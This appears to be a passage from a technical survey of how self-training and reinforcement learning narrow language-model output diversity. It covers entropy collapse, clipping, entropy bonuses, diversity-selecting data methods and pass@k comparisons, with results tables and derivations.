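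A correctness check stops the next model from learning the errors it detects, but it cannot restore a rare correct solution that the model failed to sample. It also favours approaches that succeed more often, so filtered self-training can make a model more accurate but narrower. The check may also miss some errors. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that calculates 9 × 5 as 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45, so a check of the final answer alone would keep it.

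Adding real data slows the decline. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original text at every generation, performance fell only slightly. Those runs also trained for ten passes per generation instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text.

### Variety across several models

A group of models can also hold variety that no single member has. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeated the unfiltered loop with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. Each group received the same total amount of text, split among its members. After each round, they pooled everything a group's members had written, shuffled it and divided it equally among them for the next round.

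The best number of models grew with the number of rounds. Hodel and West scored each group of models by how well its members predicted real text, averaged over all rounds so far. A single model did best only in runs of up to three rounds in one model family and up to two in another. Over ten rounds, groups of four did best in both families. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, groups of 16 did best after ten rounds. Adding 10% real text each round hardly changed the pattern.

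Hodel and West's explanation is that a model learns little from text that resembles what it already produces, while a model trained on different material may learn more from the same text. But each model in a larger group also trained on less text, which limited its exposure once the quality of the text had fallen. Training on less text was a disadvantage at the start, when the text was still real, and the group of 16 performed worst then. The experiment did not involve problem-solving or check for correctness, so it does not show that using several proposers would preserve rare correct solutions.

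### Whether imitation is to blame

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to shorten Lean proofs and found that reinforcement learning preserved less variety than expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate selected answers. This suggests that imitation is not the main cause of narrowing. In each round of expert iteration, the model proposed four shorter versions of each of 145,000 proofs. Lean checked which versions were valid, and the model trained on the shortest valid one if it was at least 20% shorter than the original.

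After two rounds of expert iteration, Gu and colleagues trained one version of the model with a third round and another with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a variant of GRPO, and the reward was the fraction of the proof's length that the model removed. They tested both versions on proofs of competition problems from two collections, miniF2F and the harder PutnamBench. The table gives the average reduction in length from a single attempt and from the best of 32.

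| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| One round | 33.4% | 67.0% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Two rounds | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Three rounds | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

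Each round of expert iteration improved every measure. Reinforcement learning improved single-attempt results much more, but on PutnamBench it lowered the best-of-32 result from 24.7% to 21.1%. On miniF2F, the two methods had nearly equal best-of-32 results.

The PutnamBench result comes from only 75 proofs, which were about four times as long as the training proofs on average. Gu and colleagues also did not match the two methods for the amount of training or how far they moved the model. Some of the extra narrowing under reinforcement learning may have happened because it changed the model more.

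The remaining variety was useful for further search. Gu and colleagues used the expert-iteration model to shorten each proof, then repeatedly shortened the best result so far. They ran eight steps, with 64 samples per step at first and 1,024 in the last two. The average proof shrank from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench.

### Rejection fine-tuning against GRPO

*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, October 2026) compared GRPO and rejection fine-tuning more directly. Each run started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and used 1,500 grade-school problems that this model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. Both methods went through the problems once, sampling eight answers to each. GRPO learned from all eight, while rejection fine-tuning imitated only the shortest correct one. A second version of rejection fine-tuning added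 a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rath and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds.

| Measure | Rejection fine-tuning | With penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy (nats; one nat is 1.44 bits) | +0.028 | +0.032 | −0.055 |
| Change in distinct final answers per problem | +0.56 | +0.52 | −1.30 |
| Share of distinct three-word sequences in correct solutions | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.436 |
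| Final pass@1 | 57.1% | 57.4% | 63.4% |
| Final pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.7% | 96.9% |

Entropy and the number of distinct answers rose under rejection fine-tuning and fell under GRPO in every seed. The count of distinct answers overstates the difference, because each problem has one correct answer and a more accurate model therefore tends to give fewer distinct answers. Comparing only correct solutions avoids this problem, and GRPO's were about 15% less varied in wording, or 14% after Rath and colleagues cut them all to the same length. That result comes from two seeds, because a logging fault destroyed the third seed's data, and differences in wording may not reflect differences in method.

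Rejection fine-tuning also failed to improve the model's single-answer accuracy, which ended one to two percentage points below that of the starting model, while GRPO raised it by about five points. On a harder set of problems, neither method significantly improved on the starting model. The experiment therefore shows that one form of imitation need not reduce variety, but it doesn't show that this method can make a model much better while keeping that variety.

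The methods differed in several ways, and Rath and colleagues did not identify which difference mattered. One plausible cause is that GRPO, unlike rejection fine-tuning, directly lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising that of correct ones. The probability removed from wrong answers tends to go to whatever the model already favours.

The choice of training target may also matter. Rejection fine-tuning used one solution per problem, so a problem that the model solved in seven of eight attempts had the same weight as one it solved once. The shortest correct solution may also differ from the model's usual one, in which case training on it shifts probability towards a less typical solution. Training on every correct answer would test these explanations, because common solutions would then make up more of the training data.

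### A form of self-distillation that narrows more

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a form of imitation that reduces the diversity of a model's answers more than GRPO does. A copy of the model, called the teacher, is given a correct answer to the problem as a demonstration. The teacher assigns probabilities to every token of the model's other attempts, and the model is trained to match those probabilities without being given the demonstration. The teacher tends to assign higher probability to attempts that resemble the demonstration, which is usually a common kind of answer.

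Their theory compares the best possible policy under each objective. In reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for leaving the starting policy π₀, the best policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β),

where R(y) is the reward for answer y. Two correct answers have the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. For self-distillation, the best policy instead satisfies

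π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(I(y) / (1 + β)).

I(y) is the logarithm of the factor by which a demonstration changes the probability of y, averaged over demonstrations. Suppose answer A starts out three times as likely as answer B, and most demonstrations resemble A. If they double A's probability on average and leave B's unchanged, the ratio becomes six to one without a penalty and about 4.2 to one with β equal to 1. Self-distillation can therefore favor the common answer even when both answers are correct and training works perfectly.

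Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find paths through graphs. Several routes led to a target, and some were shorter and therefore easier. Self-distilled models were accurate when given a single attempt, but they used fewer kinds of route than models trained with GRPO. In a harder test, the researchers removed a link from the routes to one of the two targets. The self-distilled models solved none of these graphs because they had learned to rely on the easy routes.

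The result does not apply to every use of self-distillation. In a single run of a similar method, Rath and colleagues found almost no change in variety, though the model also learned little. Ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce variety. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that a theorem-proving model's output became less varied late in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It countered this by averaging the trained model's weights with the base model's after each stage. Imitation can therefore reduce a model's variety or preserve it, depending on which answers it reinforces, how heavily it weights them and how long training continues.

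### Choosing more varied training data

Researchers can also change which answers the model trains on. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) ran six rounds of self-training on mathematics with Mistral-7B. They trained the model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers rather than using plain fine-tuning. The training raised the probability of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one and included a term for imitating the correct answer. In the ordinary version of this loop, the variety of answers fell steadily. Among correct answers, it fell by 44% on the easiest questions and 20% on the hardest.

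Sampling more answers did not solve the problem. On grade-school questions, the ordinary loop scored 0.345 on a measure of distinct word sequences in correct answers when it sampled 10 answers per question, but only 0.309 when it sampled 50. One possible reason is that the model trained on more pairs. The loop used up to five pairs of correct and incorrect answers per question, and a larger pool more often contains enough of both to make all five.

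The sampling settings may also have narrowed the data before selection. Qin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, that temperature changes them to about 96% and 4%. Assuming the software applies the temperature first, the cutoff then removes the less likely token, so no answer will include that token at that point, however many the model samples.

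DIVE's two remedies are to keep the answers from all earlier rounds and to select varied answers for training. The selection step removes extreme outliers, picks one answer at random, then repeatedly adds the answer that most increases the variety of the chosen set. The table gives the results on grade-school questions with 50 samples per question.

| Method | Variety of correct answers | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, best of 50 |
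|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 0.309 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| Keeping earlier rounds | 0.348 | 71.6% | 97.4% |
| Selecting for variety | 0.440 | 71.6% | 97.6% |
| Both | 0.448 | 72.2% | 97.2% |

Selection accounted for most of the increase. On the harder MATH problems, using both remedies raised the same measure of text diversity from 0.612 to 0.692 and single-answer accuracy from 18.6% to 19.4%, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 50 fell from 60.6% to 58.6%.

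Qin and colleagues grew the pool from 10 answers per question to 60 over six rounds, either by keeping earlier answers or by sampling a larger fresh pool each round. Keeping earlier answers preserved more variety, because the earlier models could still produce solutions that later ones had largely stopped producing. It also needed only 60 samples per question in total, while fresh sampling needed 210. Polu and colleagues had also pooled proofs from every round, which may have helped their later rounds keep improving.

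A large archive still needs a limit on how much each question contributes. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on every accepted solution gave worse results than training on only the first accepted solution to each question. The reasons it suggests include repetition, poor solutions that passed the check, and too much weight on questions with many accepted solutions.

Another option is to create varied answers deliberately. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) trains a model on different solutions that the model itself generated, so that independent samples later differ without special prompting. The method needs no verifier, but the experiments covered only one cycle of self-training and did not test whether the variety would last.

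### Penalising repeated questions

The range of questions can narrow as well as the range of answers. In some forms of self-play for language models, one model, the challenger, writes questions and another, the solver, learns to answer them. The solver's most common answer to each question serves as the label. The challenger's reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts agree on one answer, a sign that the question is neither too easy nor too hard.

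An earlier system of this kind, R-Zero, penalised questions with similar wording, but only within the current batch. The challenger could therefore repeat questions from previous rounds or reuse the same calculation in a new story. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) added a memory of past questions and a way to compare the reasoning they require. A coding model turns each question into a short program with generic variable names, so two word problems about different objects look alike if the same calculation solves both.

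The system represents each program as a list of numbers and calculates the similarity between a new question and those in memory. The penalty is

½ · max(0, M − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, A − 0.25),

where M is the similarity to the closest past question and A is the average similarity to all of them. The term with M discourages near-copies. The term with A discourages questions in areas that the challenger has already covered heavily, even if no single past question is very close. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that it keeps practising earlier skills.

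R-Zero raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, but the score fell back to 42.9 by round five. R-Diverse kept improving and reached 52.6. Removing both similarity terms lowered R-Diverse's final score by 2.7 points, and removing the program-based comparison lowered it by 2.1.

According to GPT-4o, used as a separate judge, the share of new questions that repeated earlier ones rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell only from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. The comparison depends on turning each question into a program, which is much harder for tasks without a clear sequence of calculations.

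## Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

When reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards includes nothing to preserve entropy, the model's next-token entropy usually falls sharply at the start, while accuracy rises quickly and then levels off. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) reports this pattern in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. By step 800 both figures were above 93%, so the last two thirds of training added little accuracy.

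### A formula linking entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that one curve fitted their runs on mathematics and coding:

R = −a · exp(H) + b.

R is accuracy on validation problems, H is the average next-token entropy in nats, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. The term exp(H) can be read as an effective number of options. It equals four when four tokens are equally likely, and one when the model is certain of the next token. Under this formula, accuracy therefore rises by a fixed amount for each unit drop in the effective number of options.

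At zero entropy, exp(H) equals one, so the fit implies an accuracy ceiling of b − a. If a is 20 percentage points and b is 60, a model would have an accuracy of about 20% at an entropy of 0.7 nats and about 36% at 0.2 nats. It could not pass 40%, however long training continued.

Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve on the same model, which suggests that the constants depend on the model and its data. Cui and colleagues warned that the formula may not be universal, because other groups had found different entropy patterns with other models or with training data from outside the model.

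A good fit does not show that losing entropy causes the gain. Both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could relate them even if neither affected the other. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the link in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by holding entropy near its starting level while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, kept rising and ended above that of the run in which entropy collapsed. This result doesn't contradict the formula, which describes runs without such control, but it shows that a model can improve without losing its entropy.

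Jin and colleagues also found that the link between entropy and average accuracy depends on the task. The rank correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on a test of instruction following and only −0.15 to +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks. All the training problems were mathematical. A formula fitted on one kind of problem may therefore predict performance on another kind poorly.

There is still a reason to expect learning to slow when entropy runs out. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy. A nearly deterministic model therefore receives only small updates. It also tends to give the same answer across a GRPO group, which makes every advantage in the group zero.

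### Why rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy

In a language model, the softmax function converts the logit z(a) of each possible next token a into a probability p(a). Differentiating the entropy shows how it responds to a small change in one logit:

∂H/∂z(a) = −p(a) · (log p(a) + H).

The average of log p(a) under the model's own probabilities is −H. The bracket therefore measures how far a token's log-probability lies above the average. Raising the logit of a token above that average lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a token below it increases entropy. Adding up the effects of all the logit changes Δz(a) gives

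ΔH ≈ −Σₐ p(a) · (log p(a) + H) · Δz(a) = −Cov(log p(a), Δz(a)).

In the simplest policy-gradient method, the expected change in a token's logit is η · p(a) · A(a), where η is the step size and A(a) is the token's advantage. Substituting this gives the result that Cui and colleagues use:

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p(a), p(a) · A(a)).

Entropy falls when the tokens the model already favours also have higher advantages. The derivation of this result assumes a separate logit for every token in every context, but a real network shares weights between contexts.

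In this example, a model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.802 nats. The correct token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The advantage is the reward minus the average reward, and η is 1 to make the changes easy to see.

| Correct token | Advantages of A, B, C | Logit changes | New probabilities | Entropy change by the formula | Exact entropy change |
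|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | 0.21, −0.14, −0.07 | 0.764, 0.154, 0.082 | −0.099 | −0.102 |
| C | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | −0.07, −0.02, 0.09 | 0.681, 0.205, 0.114 | +0.032 | +0.032 |

If the likely token A is correct, the update makes it likelier and entropy falls. If the rare token C is correct, the update moves probability towards it and entropy rises, but the rise is only a third as large as the fall in the first case. C's logit moves less because the model seldom samples it.

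Pretrained models are usually right more often when they are confident, so the first case is more common. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and closely followed the fall in entropy. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence was a better guide to correctness. Some of the entropy loss is therefore ordinary learning, in which the model assigns less probability to tokens that lead to wrong answers.

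Penalties have the opposite effects. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, describe four cases:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct answer, so its probability goes up | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer, so its probability goes down | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Most sampled tokens are likely ones, so rewarding correct answers generally reduces entropy, and penalizing wrong answers generally increases it. Whether entropy collapses depends on the balance between these two effects, which several features of the training setup can shift.

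### What speeds up the loss

Jin and colleagues varied these features one at a time while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems. The table shows the entropy after training and the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem. Before training, the model's entropy was about 0.37 nats and its accuracy was 20.4%.

| Training | Entropy afterwards | Average accuracy |
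|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% |
| Upper clipping limit raised | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Lower clipping limit loosened | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Lower clipping limit tightened | 0.047 | 42.2% |
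| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% |

The sign of the advantage had the largest effect. Training only on penalties left the model with about 60 times as much entropy as training only on rewards. This counts against the earlier suggestion that GRPO narrows a model more than rejection fine-tuning because it also penalizes wrong answers. The two methods train on different correct answers, which may matter more.

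GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. After the first update, the model has changed from the one that produced the answers, so the later updates are off-policy. Clipping limits this drift by using the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. The algorithm usually stops raising a token's probability once the ratio passes 1.2, and stops lowering it once the ratio drops below 0.8.

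These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a modified version of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. The first can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it. The second has a limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never stops it from rising. The upper limit therefore mostly blocks updates that would increase entropy by making rare tokens more likely. Loosening the lower limit reduces entropy because it lets training make rare tokens even less likely.

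More updates on the same batch strengthened the existing trend in entropy. With the usual limits, going from one update to four cut the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. With the higher upper limit, where entropy was rising, more updates made it rise faster. The extra updates also increased rewards on the training problems but raised test accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Less varied training problems lowered entropy too. Jin and colleagues drew smaller training sets either at random or from clusters of similar problems. Entropy fell as the sets shrank, and it was lower for the clustered sets at every size but one. Training on a clustered set of 616 problems gave about the same accuracy as training on all 17,000, so test accuracy alone would not have revealed the greater loss of entropy.

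Rounding can determine whether entropy rises or falls. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) examines bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Near −4.6, the logarithm of a token probability of 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.03 apart. The software subtracts two rounded logarithms and exponentiates the result to get the ratio used for clipping. Exponentiation enlarges upward errors more than downward ones, so the ratio is slightly too high on average. As a result, rewarded tokens reach the upper clipping limit too soon, and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late.

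Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched training to float16, which stores numbers more precisely. In one setting, entropy under DAPO then rose rapidly instead of collapsing. They made both changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. But it suggests that in some earlier reports, entropy collapse came partly from the software rather than the learning algorithm.

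### Entropy over the whole run

Final entropy predicted accuracy poorly in Jin and colleagues' experiments, ranging from 0.015 to 0.884 across the runs in the table while average accuracy stayed between 42% and 45%. Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy throughout training is more informative. A model that keeps its entropy for most of the run can find and learn from unusual solutions, even if it becomes nearly deterministic at the end.

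They compared several algorithms on Qwen-3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The two tasks were competition mathematics, with 563 training problems, and AppWorld, with 90. AppWorld is a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. Training with GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%. Training with RLOO, a similar algorithm that they ran with a single update per batch, reduced it much less.

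Runs with lower entropy throughout reached lower accuracy, but differences confined to the last steps hardly mattered. Across saved checkpoints, accuracy rose with the total entropy accumulated since the start of training. This correlation calls for caution because the total grows with every step, and accuracy usually improves with more training. The comparison between algorithms is stronger evidence, and the methods that preserved entropy did better there too. The pattern was clearer on AppWorld than on competition mathematics. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that earlier training had already tuned the Qwen-3 models heavily for such mathematics, leaving less to discover.

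Petrenko and colleagues also tested whether a collapsed model can still learn. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on one task, then continued training its best checkpoint on the other. Models first trained with GRPO did much worse on the second task than models whose first stage of training preserved entropy, whichever task came first. This may be the more serious problem for a loop that keeps retraining the same proposer, because low entropy can do little harm on current problems but leave the model less able to learn from later ones.

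### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for staying uncertain by adding α · H to the objective. The coefficient α is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than the other settings.

An adaptive entropy bonus applies only when entropy is below a target. Its strength increases slightly at each step below the target and decreases slightly at each step above it. Jin and colleagues used this method to hold entropy near its starting level. Their average accuracy across the five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO, so the clear advantage on the AIME largely disappeared in the wider average.

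Petrenko and colleagues' version, REPO, modifies the advantage instead. In its general form, it subtracts an amount that grows with the token's log-probability, so a likely token in a correct answer is reinforced less than a rare token. The strength of this adjustment doubles when entropy is below its starting level and halves when it is above. REPO uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, whereas an exact entropy bonus requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary and much more memory. REPO did better than ordinary GRPO on both of their tasks.

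A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the starting model's outputs are varied, the penalty preserves some of that variety, but it also limits learning. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the penalty stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy. *DAPO* omits the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

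Another approach gives extra advantage to tokens chosen when the model was uncertain. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy. It adds a limited entropy term to the advantage to encourage longer reasoning. Hao and colleagues found that this bonus can speed up collapse. Updates change entropy most where it is already high, so once entropy is falling, larger updates there make it fall faster. Consistent with this, the method ended Jin and colleagues' test with an entropy of 0.017, slightly below ordinary GRPO. Its average accuracy, 45.5%, was still among the highest in their study.

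### Clipping and reweighting particular tokens

DAPO's remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 within one batch instead of 0.012. The difference is small, but it can compound over many batches. In DAPO's tests, which added its changes to GRPO one after another, clip-higher raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 36% to 38%. All the changes together raised it from 30% to 50%, and the largest single gain came from dropping problems whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

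Cui and colleagues instead targeted the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. In the first training step of a seven-billion-parameter model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method removes a small random share of the high-covariance tokens from the update. Their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance, which keeps their probabilities close to those at sampling time without constraining the rest of the model. After entropy levelled off in the ordinary run, entropy with KL-Cov was more than ten times as high.

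Other groups have had less success with these methods. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks in three studies. The studies use different benchmarks, so results are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Cui and colleagues, 7B | Cui and colleagues, 32B | Jin and colleagues, 7B | Hao and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 44.0% | 44.7% |
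| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 43.5% | 44.4% |

The large gains came with the 32-billion-parameter model, which neither of the other two studies tested. Cui and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more unused ability that exploration can uncover. With seven billion parameters, the differences are small and their direction varies between studies.

Choosing exactly the right tokens may not matter either. When Jin and colleagues ignored a small random subset of the tokens with positive advantages, average accuracy was 44.9%, almost the same as with Clip-Cov, although entropy ended at 0.058 rather than Clip-Cov's 0.209. Their own method multiplies the update from positive-advantage tokens by a weight between zero and one. The weight goes down when entropy falls below 0.2 nats and up when entropy rises above that level. This method had the highest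 average accuracy in their study, 45.7%, but that was less than one percentage point above ordinary GRPO.

Hao and colleagues identified a weakness in how Clip-Cov and KL-Cov select tokens. Both methods compare a token's log-probability with the batch average, but the effect on entropy depends on how it compares with the alternatives at the same position. For individual tokens, the rank correlation between the batch-based estimate and the true entropy change was only 0.04 to 0.08. The close match that Cui and colleagues found was between averages over whole responses, so the two findings are compatible.

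Hao and colleagues' own estimate uses four things: whether clipping applies, the advantage, the token's probability and the entropy at that position. Its rank correlation with the true change was 0.61 to 0.72. Their method, STEER, gives each token the weight

exp(−α · |Ω| / max |Ω|),

where Ω is the predicted entropy change and the maximum is over the batch. They set α so that the token with the largest predicted change has a weight of 0.7. A token with half that change has a weight of about 0.84, and one with no predicted change keeps its full weight. Because the formula ignores the sign of Ω, STEER slows sharp rises in entropy as well as sharp falls.

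STEER averaged 48.6% over two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 44.2% for GRPO and 46.4% for the best alternative tested. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 45.2%, compared with 42.9% for GRPO. These gains are larger than those of most other token-level methods at this scale, but independent replication would be useful given how Clip-Cov and KL-Cov fared elsewhere.

Researchers can also raise entropy before reinforcement learning begins. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this by changing the fine-tuning data. They trained a smaller model on a stronger model's correct solutions, choosing those to which the smaller model assigned low probability, and trained it away from wrong answers to which it assigned high probability. After reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 29.0%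 on six benchmarks, compared with 22.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. Most of this lead was present before reinforcement learning began. Because the method also brings in solutions from outside the loop, it can supply approaches that the model would rarely or never have sampled, whereas an entropy bonus can only spread probability over what the model already represents.

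### When entropy is too high

More entropy is not always better. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO and found that clip-higher prevented collapse but made entropy rise sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, entropy remained high and unstable while accuracy stopped improving. A model that chooses too randomly makes stray errors in otherwise sound solutions, and it becomes harder to tell which choices earned the reward. Petrenko and colleagues also saw entropy grow out of control in some DAPO runs, and the penalty-only run in Jin and colleagues' study had the highest entropy but below-average accuracy.

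Lowering the clipping limit again did not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tried several upper limits between 1.20 and 1.28. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 32.3% with the lowest limit and peaked at 40.6% with a limit of 1.26, but training still levelled off late in the run.

They traced the rise in entropy mainly to answers with negative advantages, as the four cases above would predict. On a hard problem, most answers are wrong, so GRPO penalises many likely tokens at once. Their remedy uses a quantile of the group's rewards as the baseline instead of the average. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this baseline is either zero or one. With K = 0.4, it is zero when at most 60% of the answers are correct, and one otherwise.

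If two of eight answers are correct, the quantile method gives each correct answer an advantage of about +2.3, up from +1.7 under GRPO, and each wrong answer zero, which removes the main source of rising entropy. If seven of eight are correct, it gives the wrong answer about −3.0 and each correct answer zero. This removes the main source of falling entropy, which is reinforcing answers that the model already gives most of the time. With a suitable K, about 80% of answers had an advantage of zero. Single-attempt accuracy improved on several models, while accuracy within 16 attempts stayed about the same.

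Other methods also aim to keep entropy within a range. Petrenko and colleagues' ADAPO moves DAPO's upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32, raising it when entropy is below its starting level and lowering it when entropy is above. Chen and colleagues make the clipping limits depend on the token's probability and schedule how entropy should change during training. One schedule raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. Another lets entropy vary between a floor at 20% of its starting value and a ceiling that gradually falls. They reason that exploration is most useful early, while a model in use needs to be reliable. They report that their schedules prevented collapse and improved results on several benchmarks.

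Nobody has established the right entropy range. Cui and colleagues found no relation between the entropy level their methods produced and accuracy. With the adaptive bonus, Jin and colleagues got an average accuracy of 43.1% at a target entropy of 0.2 nats and 45.4% at a target of 0.37, compared with 45.0% when they let entropy collapse.

One reason may be that token entropy measures the wrong kind of variety. Early in Wu and colleagues' DAPO run, the high-entropy tokens included many words of doubt or reconsideration, such as "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80, formulaic words such as "so" and "let" had largely replaced them, although entropy was still high. The model's tokens had become less predictable while its reasoning followed more rigid templates. Token-level remedies have also failed to keep research ideas varied, as a later section describes.

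## Whether reinforcement learning shrinks the range of problems a model can solve

When reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, the model may lose only redundant answers, or it may lose its only way of solving some problems. Researchers usually test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem before and after training, then comparing the share of problems it solves at least once (pass@k at large k). They have disagreed about the results since 2025.

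### Starting models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and for Llama-3.1-8B, using six mathematics benchmarks and further tests of coding and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

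An invented example with two problems shows how average accuracy can rise while reach falls.

| Model | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 4% | 17% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0.2% | 40% | 56% |

The starting model overtakes the trained one at five attempts. With eight rollouts per problem, the starting model fails all eight attempts at problem 2 about 72% of the time, so most GRPO groups for that problem give no reward signal, while updates from problem 1 keep changing the weights that both problems share. Whether a model "can solve" a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. In 2,000 attempts, the trained model would still solve problem 2 at least once about 98% of the time.

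Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, testing it on 821 held-out competition problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, and the range of problems the model could solve shrank mostly after that. But when Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the same problems, three of them produced models that solved as many problems as the starting model, or slightly more, when given 256 attempts at each.

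They also made the stronger claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models. On the 2024 AIME, a trained seven-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 its starting model solved. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though this check covered only two problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k tested.

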